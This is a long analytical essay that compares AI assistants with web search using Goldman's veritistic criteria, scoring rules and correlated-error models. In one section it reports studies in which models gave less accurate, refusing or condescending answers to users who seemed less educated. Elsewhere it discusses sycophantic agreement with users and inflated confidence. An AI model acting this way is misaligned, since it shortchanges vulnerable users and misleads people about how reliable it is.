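The main assistants have free versions, so for many people getting an answer mostly takes effort rather than money. Assistants reduce this effort. In Khodakov's first task, Grok users opened about 4 web pages on average and DuckDuckGo users about 23. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants rated the experience of using the AI tool 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for search, although they had to write longer questions with the AI tool. Familiarity matters too. In an Australian experiment on finding health services, participants thought Google would take less effort to learn than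 Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

The effort of checking an assistant's answers is easier to overlook. The tool in the car experiment saved 1.8 minutes per comparison, so spending that long checking each answer would have cancelled the saving. Two studies of university students suggest that checking often takes longer. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students who used only GPT finished their tasks in about 19 minutes and those who used only Google in 24, while students who used both took 30. In *Search in Transition* (2026), which used English test problems, students took 24 minutes with AI tools alone and 31 with search alone, and combining the tools again took longer. In both studies, the students who combined the tools were the most accurate. Much of the time assistants save seems to be time people would otherwise have spent comparing sources.

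It can still be sensible not to check an answer. If one in eight answers about how to vote is wrong and each takes a minute to check, a voter spends eight minutes, on average, to catch one error. Most people would spend that long to avoid missing a registration deadline, but not to avoid being wrong about an old film. Some users appear to make this tradeoff knowingly. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), the researcher Nick Hagar said of people who get news from AI, "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect."

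Showing people where to look is an easy way to make checking less work. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted in red the numbers for which the model had low confidence. On a difficult comparison, 53% of people who saw the highlighting chose correctly, compared with 26% of those who saw plain text. Most of those who saw highlighting asked at least one more question before deciding, so they spent some extra time, but mostly on answers that needed it. The experimenters had made sure that the wrong numbers were low-confidence ones, and such warnings would help less with errors that a model makes with high confidence.

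Users do not see how much computing a provider uses to answer them. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) notes that language models need more computing than search engines and so respond more slowly. People in the experiments still finished sooner with language models. The paper also cites older estimates of 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide for a Google search and about 5 grams per document for models based on BERT, an early language model. These estimates can't be used to compare an assistant's answer with a search, because one is per query, the other is per document, and neither describes a current assistant.

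### How many people gain

Goldman's fecundity criterion counts only the people who gain true beliefs, whereas in everyday English a fecund idea is one that leads to many others. A bus timetable can therefore have high fecundity without leading to any discoveries. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture has low fecundity so far because few people can follow it, although it may lead to a great deal of new mathematics.

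Even an assistant with over a billion weekly users benefits fewer people than use it, because some would have learned the same thing from their baseline source. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In their experiment, people learned about as much from a search engine as from a chatbot. Chatbots therefore increased the number of informed voters only if some of the voters who used them would not otherwise have searched.

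A large total gain in true beliefs can also go to only a few people. Suppose a town has 100 people who can already answer 80 of 100 important questions and 100 people who can answer 50. One assistant raises the first group to 95 and does nothing for the second. Another raises the first group to 82 and the second to 60. The first assistant adds 1,500 true beliefs in total and the second adds 1,200. But the second is more fecund because it benefits twice as many people. It also narrows the gap between the groups from 30 questions to 22, while the first widens it to 45.

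Fecundity counts the people who gain true beliefs, so it leaves out anyone who ends up worse off. If an assistant informs 90 people and misleads 10, its fecundity is the same as if it had informed 90 and had no effect on the other 10.

### Age and interest in news

People who use chatbots for news tend to be heavy news consumers already. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. Use is also high among people on the far left and far right, at around 15%, which the institute attributes to their greater interest in news. Many of these people would probably have seen the same stories elsewhere, so the gain per user is likely to be small.

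Use also differs by age, at 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. It grew fastest in the past year among people aged 25 to 34. The difference in what people learn could be larger or smaller than the difference in use. A young person who would otherwise have read no news might gain more than an older person who already reads a newspaper.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) offers some evidence on who learns most from using a chatbot. It tested one that helps voters compare parties. The odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge were 2.4 times as high for daily users of AI chatbots as for people who rarely or never used them. Participants with fairly high political interest reported larger gains than the most interested, who may have already known much of what the chatbot told them. People with fairly low confidence in their own grasp of politics also reported larger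 gains. All of these gains are self-reported, and people who like chatbots may overestimate how much they have learned.

### Language and payment

An assistant can answer in dozens of languages, so its potential reach is wider than any newspaper's. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% told the Reuters Institute that they do so partly to translate news into their preferred language. Translation may be one of the clearest gains in fecundity, since many of these readers could not otherwise have read the story.

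The quality of answers varies by language. The EBU found faults in all the languages it tested, but journalists at different broadcasters graded the answers, so its results are a weak basis for ranking languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit is more useful for this because it tested the same models on voting questions in English and Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish. A Spanish speaker could still gain more than an English speaker if her alternative is an official website she can't read, so to say who gains more, one also has to know how well informed each group would be without the assistant.

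Accuracy can also depend on whether the user pays. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* (Simmich, 2025) tested AI search tools in September 2024 on questions about the Australian health system, and every paid tool was substantially more accurate than every free one. The test was small, with three attempts per tool and one person scoring them, and companies change what free users get with each release, so the gap may be quite different now. If a similar gap persists, people who can't afford a subscription get less accurate answers and may not know it, because free answers look just as polished.

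Simmich then randomly assigned 97 people in Queensland to use Google or Copilot. The Copilot group used the free version because paying for subscriptions was not feasible. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 68% for Copilot and 66% for Google. Copilot users were clearly better at naming the government service that handles aged care applications, with 84% right compared with 58%. On another task, 28 of 44 Copilot users gave a correct phone number, compared with 38 of 48 Google users, though that difference could be chance.

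The scoring may have favored Copilot. Participants earned points for correct information and lost none for errors, and Copilot users wrote longer answers, with a median of 158 characters against 65. Someone who copied out a long reply that mixed true and false claims would score well. So the experiment measured something close to power and provides little evidence about reliability.

### Education and fluency in English

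An assistant may also give different people different answers to the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this on GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. Before each question they placed a short biography of the supposed asker, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

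All three models answered the questions about misconceptions significantly less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English than when they were given no biography. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most when the supposed user had both little education and weak English. Country mattered less for highly educated users, though Claude did worse for those from Iran.

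Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4% when it saw no biography. It sometimes said the question seemed to be outside the person's experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Many of its replies to less educated users were condescending, and some mocked their way of speaking. An average score would not show that the same model had more power for some users than for others.

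One possible explanation is how models are trained. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A model might therefore learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. The experiment did not test this explanation.

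The results are a warning more than an estimate of present harm. People don't normally introduce themselves to an assistant with a biography, and a model wrote many of the biographies used in the tests, with exaggerated traits. The three models tested are also long out of date. But assistants can now draw on details from earlier conversations, so a system may have information about a user's schooling or origins even if she doesn't include it with her question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only English, so their results don't show whether a non-native speaker would avoid the problem by writing in her own language.

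In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's education made less difference to how well they did with ChatGPT than with Google. This is plausible, because an assistant does much of the work of choosing good pages and combining what they contain, which a search engine leaves to the reader. But Jaidka and Furniturewala concluded in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

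These findings could all be right. An assistant may give a less educated person a worse answer than it gives a professor and still help her more, if she would have struggled with a search engine and he would not. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people with little education or weak English and compare what they learn with and without an assistant. The existing trials include few such people. Simmich chose the health questions after a meeting with residents of a rural town who had trouble finding services. But 74% of the participants lived in major cities, and participants rated their own computer skills at about 8 out of 9 on average.

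## Combining the criteria into one measure

An assistant can be faster than a search engine and reach more people, yet be wrong more often. If we grade it separately on each of Goldman's five criteria, we still can't tell whether people know more because the assistant exists. The philosopher Don Fallis had the same problem when he assessed Wikipedia, and he addressed it by argument, while Goldman proposed a formula.

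### Wikipedia and its alternatives

Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, asked whether Wikipedia makes people more or less likely to gain knowledge. He began with the case against it. Anyone can edit an article anonymously and without expertise. Experts may stay away because other editors don't defer to them and they get no credit for their work. Some contributors lie, and others don't care what is true. The comedian Stephen Colbert encouraged his viewers to edit the article on African elephants to say that the elephant population had tripled in six months.

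Fallis first replied that Wikipedia was more accurate than these worries suggest. The journal *Nature* had found it only slightly less reliable than *Encyclopædia Britannica* on science. Results on other subjects were mixed. When Magnus compared a few philosophy articles without knowing which encyclopedia they came from, he found more major errors in Wikipedia but many more minor ones in *Britannica*. A study of medical articles found no inaccuracies in Wikipedia but several significant omissions.

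He then questioned the comparison with *Britannica*. Without Wikipedia, most people would search online and read whatever free website came up. Studies had found a lot of false information on such sites, and fewer people check them for mistakes than check Wikipedia. If Wikipedia is almost as reliable as *Britannica*, it is presumably more reliable than these sites.

The last step brings in the other criteria. Wikipedia was several times larger than *Britannica* (power), new material appeared without an editor's approval (speed), and anyone with an internet connection could read it for free (fecundity). Whether these advantages make up for some extra errors depends on what the reader needs. Many physicists read new papers that nobody but the author has checked, because they want results quickly. Someone choosing a medical treatment should double-check what any encyclopedia tells her. Fallis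 concluded that in many circumstances Wikipedia's advantages may well outweigh its being less reliable. He added that Wikipedia contains plenty of accurate information, so it does not merely spread bad information faster.

Fallis seems right about the baseline, but he inferred, rather than measured, how Wikipedia compares with the websites its readers would otherwise have used. The studies he relied on compared it with reference works. He also gave no way to tell how large a shortfall would be too large. That hardly matters when the shortfall is slight, but it matters a great deal for assistants, which did much better than search in some experiments and much worse in others.

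The baseline for an assistant also varies from person to person. In 2008 it was reasonable to imagine everyone reading a random website instead. Someone who now asks an assistant about a medieval king might otherwise have read Wikipedia, an AI summary at the top of a search page, or nothing. If she would have read nothing, the baseline is whatever she already believed.

### Goldman's formula

In his 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World*, Goldman defined the veritistic value of a person's belief state on a question as her credence in the true answer. If it is going to rain tomorrow and Mary is 80% confident that it will, her belief state has a value of 0.8.

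Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, explains how Goldman extended his measure from one person to a group. Four people wonder whether a claim is true, and it is. Their credences are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55. They then use some practice to find out, such as asking a friend, and their credences become 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.75. The practice gets credit for the gain of 0.20, even though the third person is now further from the truth. Because one success could be luck, Goldman also averaged the change over many applications of the practice, with different groups and different starting beliefs.

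With N people and Q questions, the formula is:

V = (the sum of everyone's credences in the true answers) / (N × Q)

The value of an institution is then V with the institution minus V with the baseline source.

In an invented example, everyone starts with a credence of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. An assistant gives the right answer 90% of the time, and everyone moves to a credence of 0.9 in whatever it answers. The average credence in the truth becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

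Searching the web gives the right answer 95% of the time, but only 40% of people finish the search. Those who do also reach 0.9 confidence in the answer they find, so their average confidence in the right answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. The rest stay at 0.5. The overall average is 0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.644. If search is the baseline source, the assistant is worth 0.176, although its answers are less reliable.

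The result depends on power and fecundity as well as reliability. People keep their old credence when a source leaves their question unanswered or never reaches them, and this lowers the average. Speed matters because the result also depends on when credences are measured. If people had more time, more of them would finish the search, and search would overtake the assistant once about 89% did. The formula only partly covers efficiency, since it accounts for people who give up because searching is too much work, but not for the effort of those who carry on.

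### Why the formula rewards overconfidence

Now suppose the users trust the assistant completely, so that each has a credence of 1 in its answer. The assistant is still right 90% of the time, so the average credence in the truth rises from 0.82 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.90. By Goldman's formula, the assistant is now more valuable, even though its answers are no better and one user in ten is now certain of something false.

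This happens with any source that is right more often than not. If the source is right with probability q, and users have credence x in its answers, their average credence in the truth is qx + (1 − q)(1 − x). When q is above 0.5, this average rises with x until x reaches 1. An AI company could therefore improve its grade just by making its assistant sound more certain.

The usual fix is a quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared distance between a person's credence and the truth. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in an answer scores 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, if the answer is true and 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, if it is false. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, users with a credence of 0.9 in its answers average 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19, or 0.91. If they trust it completely, the average falls to 0.90.

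| Situation | Goldman's formula | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone undecided at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Search, which 40% of people finish | 0.644 | 0.83 |
| Assistant, with a credence of 0.9 in its answers | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Assistant, with complete trust | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The assistant still beats search by the quadratic score, though search would now catch up once 80% of people finished it.

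The average quadratic score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (x − q)², where q is the source's reliability and x is users' credence in its answers. Only the last term depends on how far users trust the source, and it is zero when their trust matches its reliability. Trusting the source too little lowers the score as much as trusting it too much by the same amount. This assistant is right 90% of the time, so users with a credence of 0.8 in its answers would average 0.90, the same as users with a credence of 1.

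Statisticians call a score proper if a person maximizes her expected score by reporting her actual credence, and strictly proper if any other report would lower it. The quadratic score is strictly proper, and forecasters use a version of it called the Brier score. Goldman's formula is improper because a weather forecaster trying to maximize her expected score would say that rain was certain whenever she thought it more likely than not.

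The choice of score can change whether a source seems to do good or harm. If an assistant is right only 70% of the time and users who started out undecided trust it completely, their average score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 by Goldman's formula but falls from 0.75 to 0.70 by the quadratic score. Their quadratic score would have risen to 0.79 if they had only 70% confidence in its answers, so whether the same assistant informs or misleads people can depend on how much they trust it.

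Some philosophers doubt that caring about truth is enough to justify requiring proper scores. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, describe two alternatives that raise the distance from the truth to the power of 1.5 or 3 instead of squaring it. Both give the best score for certainty in a truth and the worst for certainty in a falsehood. But if someone knows that a claim has a 70% chance of being true, her expected score is best with a credence of about 0.84 under the first rule and 0.60 under the second. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard compare this with marking exams, where a teacher who takes marks off for wrong answers and one who doesn't may both care about accuracy but want to encourage different attitudes to risk.

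They may be right that the value of truth alone does not single out proper scores. But anyone grading an information institution has a separate reason to use one, because under the first of their rules, as under Goldman's formula, a company can gain when its users are more confident than its accuracy warrants.

*We Ought to Agree* (Kopec, 2012) points out an odd consequence of the repair. Any group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging their credences. Goldman's four people started with an average quadratic score of 0.725. If they had all adopted their average credence of 0.55, their score would have risen to about 0.80 without anyone learning anything new. Their score would also have risen if the claim had been false. Goldman's original formula shows no change, since the average credence stays at 0.55. Because the claim was true, the person who started at 0.9 would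 have become less accurate, so averaging can improve a group's score while lowering that of its best-informed member.

### Which questions count

A grade also depends on which questions go into the average. Someone who learns that a meeting is on Tuesday also learns that it isn't on Monday, Wednesday or Thursday, but that shouldn't count as four gains. Goldman avoided this problem by counting only questions that interest the person. But this leaves out questions she ought to ask. If she has never wondered whether her two medicines are safe together, an assistant's grade doesn't fall when it fails to warn her.

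The questions that interest people can also depend on the source they use. Assistants invite follow-up questions, and if these are easy, the average score rises even if the answers to the original questions are no better. To compare an assistant with its baseline fairly, researchers should choose the questions in advance and use the same ones for both.

Evaluators then have to decide how much each question matters. Suppose a woman has nine questions about old films and one about her medicine. After she uses an assistant, her beliefs average 0.91 on the films by the quadratic score and 0.75 on the medicine, the same score she would get if she were undecided. After she uses search, they average 0.83 on the films and 0.95 on the medicine. With equal weights, the assistant scores higher overall, 0.894 to 0.842. Search scores higher if the medicine question counts more than 3.6 times as much as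 each film question.

The same question can matter more for one person than for another. Fallis, in *Epistemic Value Theory and Information Ethics*, discusses Goldman's example of a ship's crew. Particular sailors need to know particular things, and a high average level of knowledge across the crew is no substitute. Philosophers also disagree about whether one should add up knowledge across people at all.

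Weights like these come from practical needs, and Goldman worried about letting such needs dominate a theory meant to be about truth. But equal weights are also a choice, and they make a drug interaction count no more than the cast of a film. It seems better to choose weights openly and report how far they would have to change to reverse the result. A patient can do much more with the information that search scores higher if her medicine matters at least four times as much as a film than with a single overall grade.

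### How much worse error is than ignorance

A combined measure, like a benchmark, has a built-in penalty for errors. On a yes-or-no question, Goldman's formula gives 1 for certainty in the truth, 0.5 for being undecided and 0 for certainty in the falsehood. Compared with being undecided, a false belief therefore lowers the score by as much as a true one raises it. The quadratic score gives 1, 0.75 and 0, so a false belief lowers the score by three times as much as a true one raises it. By the quadratic score, complete trust in a source therefore does an undecided person harm when the source is right less than 75% of the time.

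The ratio changes if a question has more than two possible answers. A common version of the quadratic score adds up the squared distances for all the options. If an undecided person considers n options equally likely, a false belief worsens the score (n + 1)/(n − 1) times as much as a true one improves it. The ratio is 3 for two options, about 1.7 for four and almost exactly 1 for the 365 possible dates of a birthday.

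Goldman's formula does much worse on birthdays. Someone with no idea of the date has a credence of 1/365, or about 0.003, in the right one. If she becomes certain of a wrong date, that credence falls only from 0.003 to 0. An assistant that guessed at birthdays, as DeepSeek-V3 did, would therefore lose almost nothing under the formula for its wrong answers.

Other proper scores penalize confident error more severely. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of a person's credence in the truth, and it falls to minus infinity if she is certain of a falsehood. A single user certain of one false answer would outweigh any number of users with true beliefs, which makes the score hard to use for grading an institution.

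But the quadratic score has its own defect. In a 2016 paper listed on PhilArchive, Fallis and Peter Lewis argue that it can give a person a worse score after evidence has ruled out a false hypothesis. For example, a detective gives a 10% chance that the butler is guilty, 50% the cook and 40% the gardener, and the butler is in fact guilty. When she learns that the gardener was abroad, Bayes's rule raises her credence to 17% for the butler and 83% for the cook. She has ruled out a false theory and become more confident in the true one, but her total squared distance from the truth has grown from 1.22 to 1.39 because she has also become much more confident that the cook did it.

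One way to choose among proper scores is to consider how people use their beliefs. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein argues that a practically rational person will measure how bad inaccuracy is with a strictly proper score, and that the right score depends on the decisions she expects to face.

The squares could come from a simple bet. A ticket pays $1 if a claim is true, and its price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. A woman with credence c in the claim buys the ticket if the price is below c. If the claim is true, she misses a profit whenever the price is above c, and her average loss is (1 − c)²/2. If the claim is false, she wastes money whenever the price is below c, and her average loss is c²/2. Each loss is half the squared distance between her credence and the truth. With a credence of 0.9, she loses an average of half a cent if the claim is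 true and 40.5 cents if it is false.

The quadratic score therefore suits someone whose decisions call for all levels of confidence equally often. A pharmacist mostly makes decisions that require near-certainty, so a score suited to her would give more weight to the difference between 90% and 99% than to the difference between 40% and 50%.

### When an answer can be expected to help

The examples so far have assumed how far people trust a source. Bayes's rule specifies how far they should, and according to Goldman and Shaked's theorem, from *Results on inquiry and truth possession* (1991), people who follow it with accurate estimates increase their credence in the truth on average. Consider a user who knows that an assistant is right 90% of the time and who has a credence of 0.8 in the true answer. Her credence should rise to 0.973 if the assistant agrees with her and fall to 0.308 if it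 disagrees. The fall is almost three times as large as the rise, but it happens only a ninth as often. Her expected credence in the truth after asking is therefore 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.91, up from 0.8. Someone who began with a credence of 0.2 in the truth could expect to reach 0.63.

Fallis and Liddell (2002), in *Further results on inquiry and truth possession*, showed that this guarantee does not extend to bounded proper scores, which have a best and a worst possible value. Under the quadratic score, which is bounded, the user who started at 0.8 can expect their score to fall from 0.960 to 0.951 after asking. The user who started at 0.2 can expect theirs to rise from 0.36 to 0.82.

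Asking is still sensible for both of them. A person who is 80% confident doesn't know whether she is right. She sees an 80% chance that she will lose about 0.009 on average by asking and a 20% chance that she will gain about 0.46, so she should expect to gain about 0.085. Fallis and Liddell call such a gain "subjectively" expected. If people who are 80% confident are in fact right 80% of the time, the group as a whole will gain too, although the members who were already right will end up slightly worse off on average.

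Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a similar theorem about decisions. A person who updates by Bayes's rule should expect an informed decision to be at least as good as an uninformed one. Like the subjective version of Goldman and Shaked's result, the theorem concerns what she should expect in advance, and the informed decision may still turn out worse.

Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on Probabilistic Inference*, doubted the importance of Goldman's result for two reasons. He thought that it is harder than it sounds to estimate the reliability of evidence accurately in the sense the result requires, and that being likely to end up closer to the truth is less valuable than it sounds. The first reason is more serious for assistants because their error rates vary so much between kinds of question.

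### Simulating a whole community

Even with an agreed formula, measuring everyone's credences on every question, with and without an institution, would be very hard. Goldman admitted this but thought it useful to be clear about what one is looking for, just as a company benefits from listing the qualifications for a job even if it is hard to tell which applicant has them. Olsson replied that writing the list would be a waste of time if nobody could ever tell whether an applicant had the qualifications.

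Olsson argues that we can evaluate many practices without knowing which answers are true, because they work equally well whatever the answer is. For example, a good meteorologist is as likely to be right on wet days as on dry ones. One who always predicts rain is right only on wet days, so her value depends on how often it rains. For a source like her, Olsson proposes calculating the value separately for each possible answer and averaging the results, weighted by each answer's probability.

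The sycophantic assistant in the earlier example, which agrees with 95% of users who are right and 90% of those who are wrong, is like the second meteorologist. It sides with the truth 61% of the time if 60% of users start out right, and 86.5% of the time if 90% do. Testing it on well-informed users would therefore make it look much more reliable than it is for people who need help.

To handle the large amount of calculation, Olsson and Staffan Angere wrote a program called Laputa, which simulates people investigating a question and talking to one another. Each simulated person has a starting credence, a chance of investigating, a level of accuracy, and some trust in her own findings and in other people. At each step she may investigate, speak or listen, and the program uses Bayes's rule to update her beliefs and her trust. After many steps, it calculates how far the average credence in the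 truth has risen. It can repeat this for thousands of randomly generated communities that share one practice, such as telling the truth, and average the results.

Olsson tested the program on cases where the answer seemed obvious. Communication had no value when the simulated people investigated no better than chance, and its value rose with their accuracy. He then compared truth-tellers, who asserted a claim when their credence in it was above 0.9, with liars, who asserted it when their credence was below 0.1. Over 100 steps, truth-telling raised the average credence in the truth by 0.292, out of a possible 0.5. Lying still raised it by 0.098, because the listeners gradually learned to believe the opposite of what the liars told them.

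That result depends on listeners being able to learn from experience that a source is deceiving them, which real users may not do. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who talked to a misleading chatbot reported more trust in AI afterward. Laputa, as Olsson described it, also measured value with Goldman's original formula, so it would raise a practice's score for making people overconfident. The program could use a quadratic score instead, but researchers simulating AI assistants would still need realistic figures for how much people trust the assistants and how that trust changes after a mistake.

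## When everyone gets the same answers (homogenization)

Goldman's formula averages people's credences, so a community gets the same score whether its members make the same mistakes or different ones. The difference matters when millions of people take answers from a few similar assistants. Homogenization happens when the answers different people get, and the beliefs they form, become more alike. Answers can be alike in wording, opinion or error, and discussions of homogenization often don't distinguish between these.

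Suppose a thousand people ask an assistant for a wedding toast, for its view on whether 16-year-olds should vote, and for the year a treaty was signed. If everyone gets nearly the same toast, weddings become duller, but nobody believes anything false. If everyone comes away in favor of a lower voting age, public debate may suffer, but Goldman's test can measure little of the harm, because people disagree about whether such questions have true answers. If everyone gets the right year, they agree on a truth, which is a good result by veritism's standard. The sameness directly threatens what people know only if everyone gets the same wrong year. This is correlated error, the tendency of different sources to be wrong on the same questions, often in the same way.

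Similar opinions could still do indirect harm, for example if people who agree about a policy stop looking for evidence against it.

### Similar wording

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 requests from real conversations that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times, and a program scored how close any two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to begin part of an advertisement.

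These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and those score only about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but the headline figures exaggerate it.

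Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80% used a river, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. The answers were still very repetitive, but they had some variety, and changing the prompt brought out more.

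Neither study collected answers from people. Wenger and Kenett did, and found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do (cited in Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). So the similarity in wording is probably real, but it isn't evidence about error, because none of these requests has a wrong answer in the ordinary sense.

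### Why shared mistakes last

Suppose everyone in a town uses the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and believes what it tells them. On average, 90% of the beliefs they get from it are true. The average would be the same if each person used a different, equally accurate assistant. But when the town shares one assistant, everyone is wrong on the same tenth of the questions, whereas with many independent assistants, about a tenth of the town is wrong on each question and the rest know the answer.

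People who share an assistant lose a chance to catch its mistakes later, when they talk to one another. On yes-or-no questions, two neighbors with independent assistants that are each right 90% of the time will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and each disagreement gives them a reason to check. They will both be wrong only 1% of the time. If they share an assistant that gives them the same answers, they will never disagree, and they will both be wrong 10% of the time. When that happens, nobody in town has the right answer, so the mistake lasts until someone looks elsewhere.

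Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the formula for how often two sources are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both sources are always wrong on the same questions. If two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time and r is 0.4, they are both wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, of questions. Someone who checks the first assistant's yes-or-no answers against the second's will therefore miss 46% of the first assistant's mistakes, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

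### What another source is worth

An eighteenth-century result, Condorcet's jury theorem, explains why people consult several sources. If voters on a yes-or-no question are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Take five independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens 94% of the time:

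0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94

If the five sources always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and four of the five add nothing. For cases in between, statisticians use a formula for the effective number of sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the number of independent sources whose average would be as stable as the average of n correlated ones. The table shows how quickly it falls as r rises. The last column uses a simple model in which all five sources give the same answer on a fraction r of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

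| Correlation of errors (r) | Effective number of 5 sources | Effective number of 100 sources | How often a majority of 5 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The effective number of independent sources never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between sources, no matter how many are added. At a correlation of 0.4, a million sources are equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones.

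Goldman (2001) reached a similar conclusion about human experts. In *Experts*, he asked whether a layperson should side with whichever view more experts hold. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, yet learning that a thousand of them agree with him should not make anyone more confident that he is right. Likewise, hearing a rumor from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no better evidence than hearing it once.

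He proved the point with Bayes's rule. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by four and raises an undecided listener's credence from 0.50 to 0.80. If a second expert with the same record independently reaches the same opinion, the odds multiply by four again and the credence rises to 0.94. A blind follower would agree with the first expert whether the claim was true or false, so his agreement leaves the credence at 0.80.

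This holds even if the follower doesn't always agree with the expert. If he agrees with her 40% of the time, but is just as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement is still worthless as evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." His agreement is evidence only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. For example, if he would agree 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, his agreement raises the listener's credence from 0.80 to 0.86.

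Goldman describes two ways for a second opinion to be partly independent in this sense. The second expert may have separate evidence, as another eyewitness or laboratory would. Or he may check the first expert's reasons for flaws, so that he would probably have noticed if she was wrong. A few experts like this can be better evidence than many followers.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, when people choose carefully whom to follow. If a thousand patients each compared several doctors before settling on the same one, their choice is some evidence in her favor, even though they now repeat whatever she tells them. But once a listener has taken into account how they chose her, hearing them repeat her latest advice adds no further evidence.

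Published sources can repeat one another in the same way. A voter who saw Wedgewood's invented polls in an AI answer and again in the *New York Times* might have thought the newspaper confirmed the AI answer, but the two were effectively one source for those polls.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

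Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would produce, and the study doesn't show how much more often. But the result makes checking one assistant's answer against another's less reliable. Suppose two assistants are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they err independently and pick their wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If instead their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time, which makes it wrong four times as often.

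Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because the best models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. Good models may also have learned all the easy material, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard questions.

If the pattern holds, assistants will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but more of their remaining mistakes will be shared. Two assistants with 80% accuracy whose mistakes are independent are both wrong on 4% of questions, while two with 95% accuracy that share every mistake are both wrong on 5%. Almost everyone would be better off with the more accurate pair, since a person who asks only one assistant would get correct answers 95% of the time instead of 80%. Only someone who always compared the two and investigated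 every disagreement might do slightly worse.

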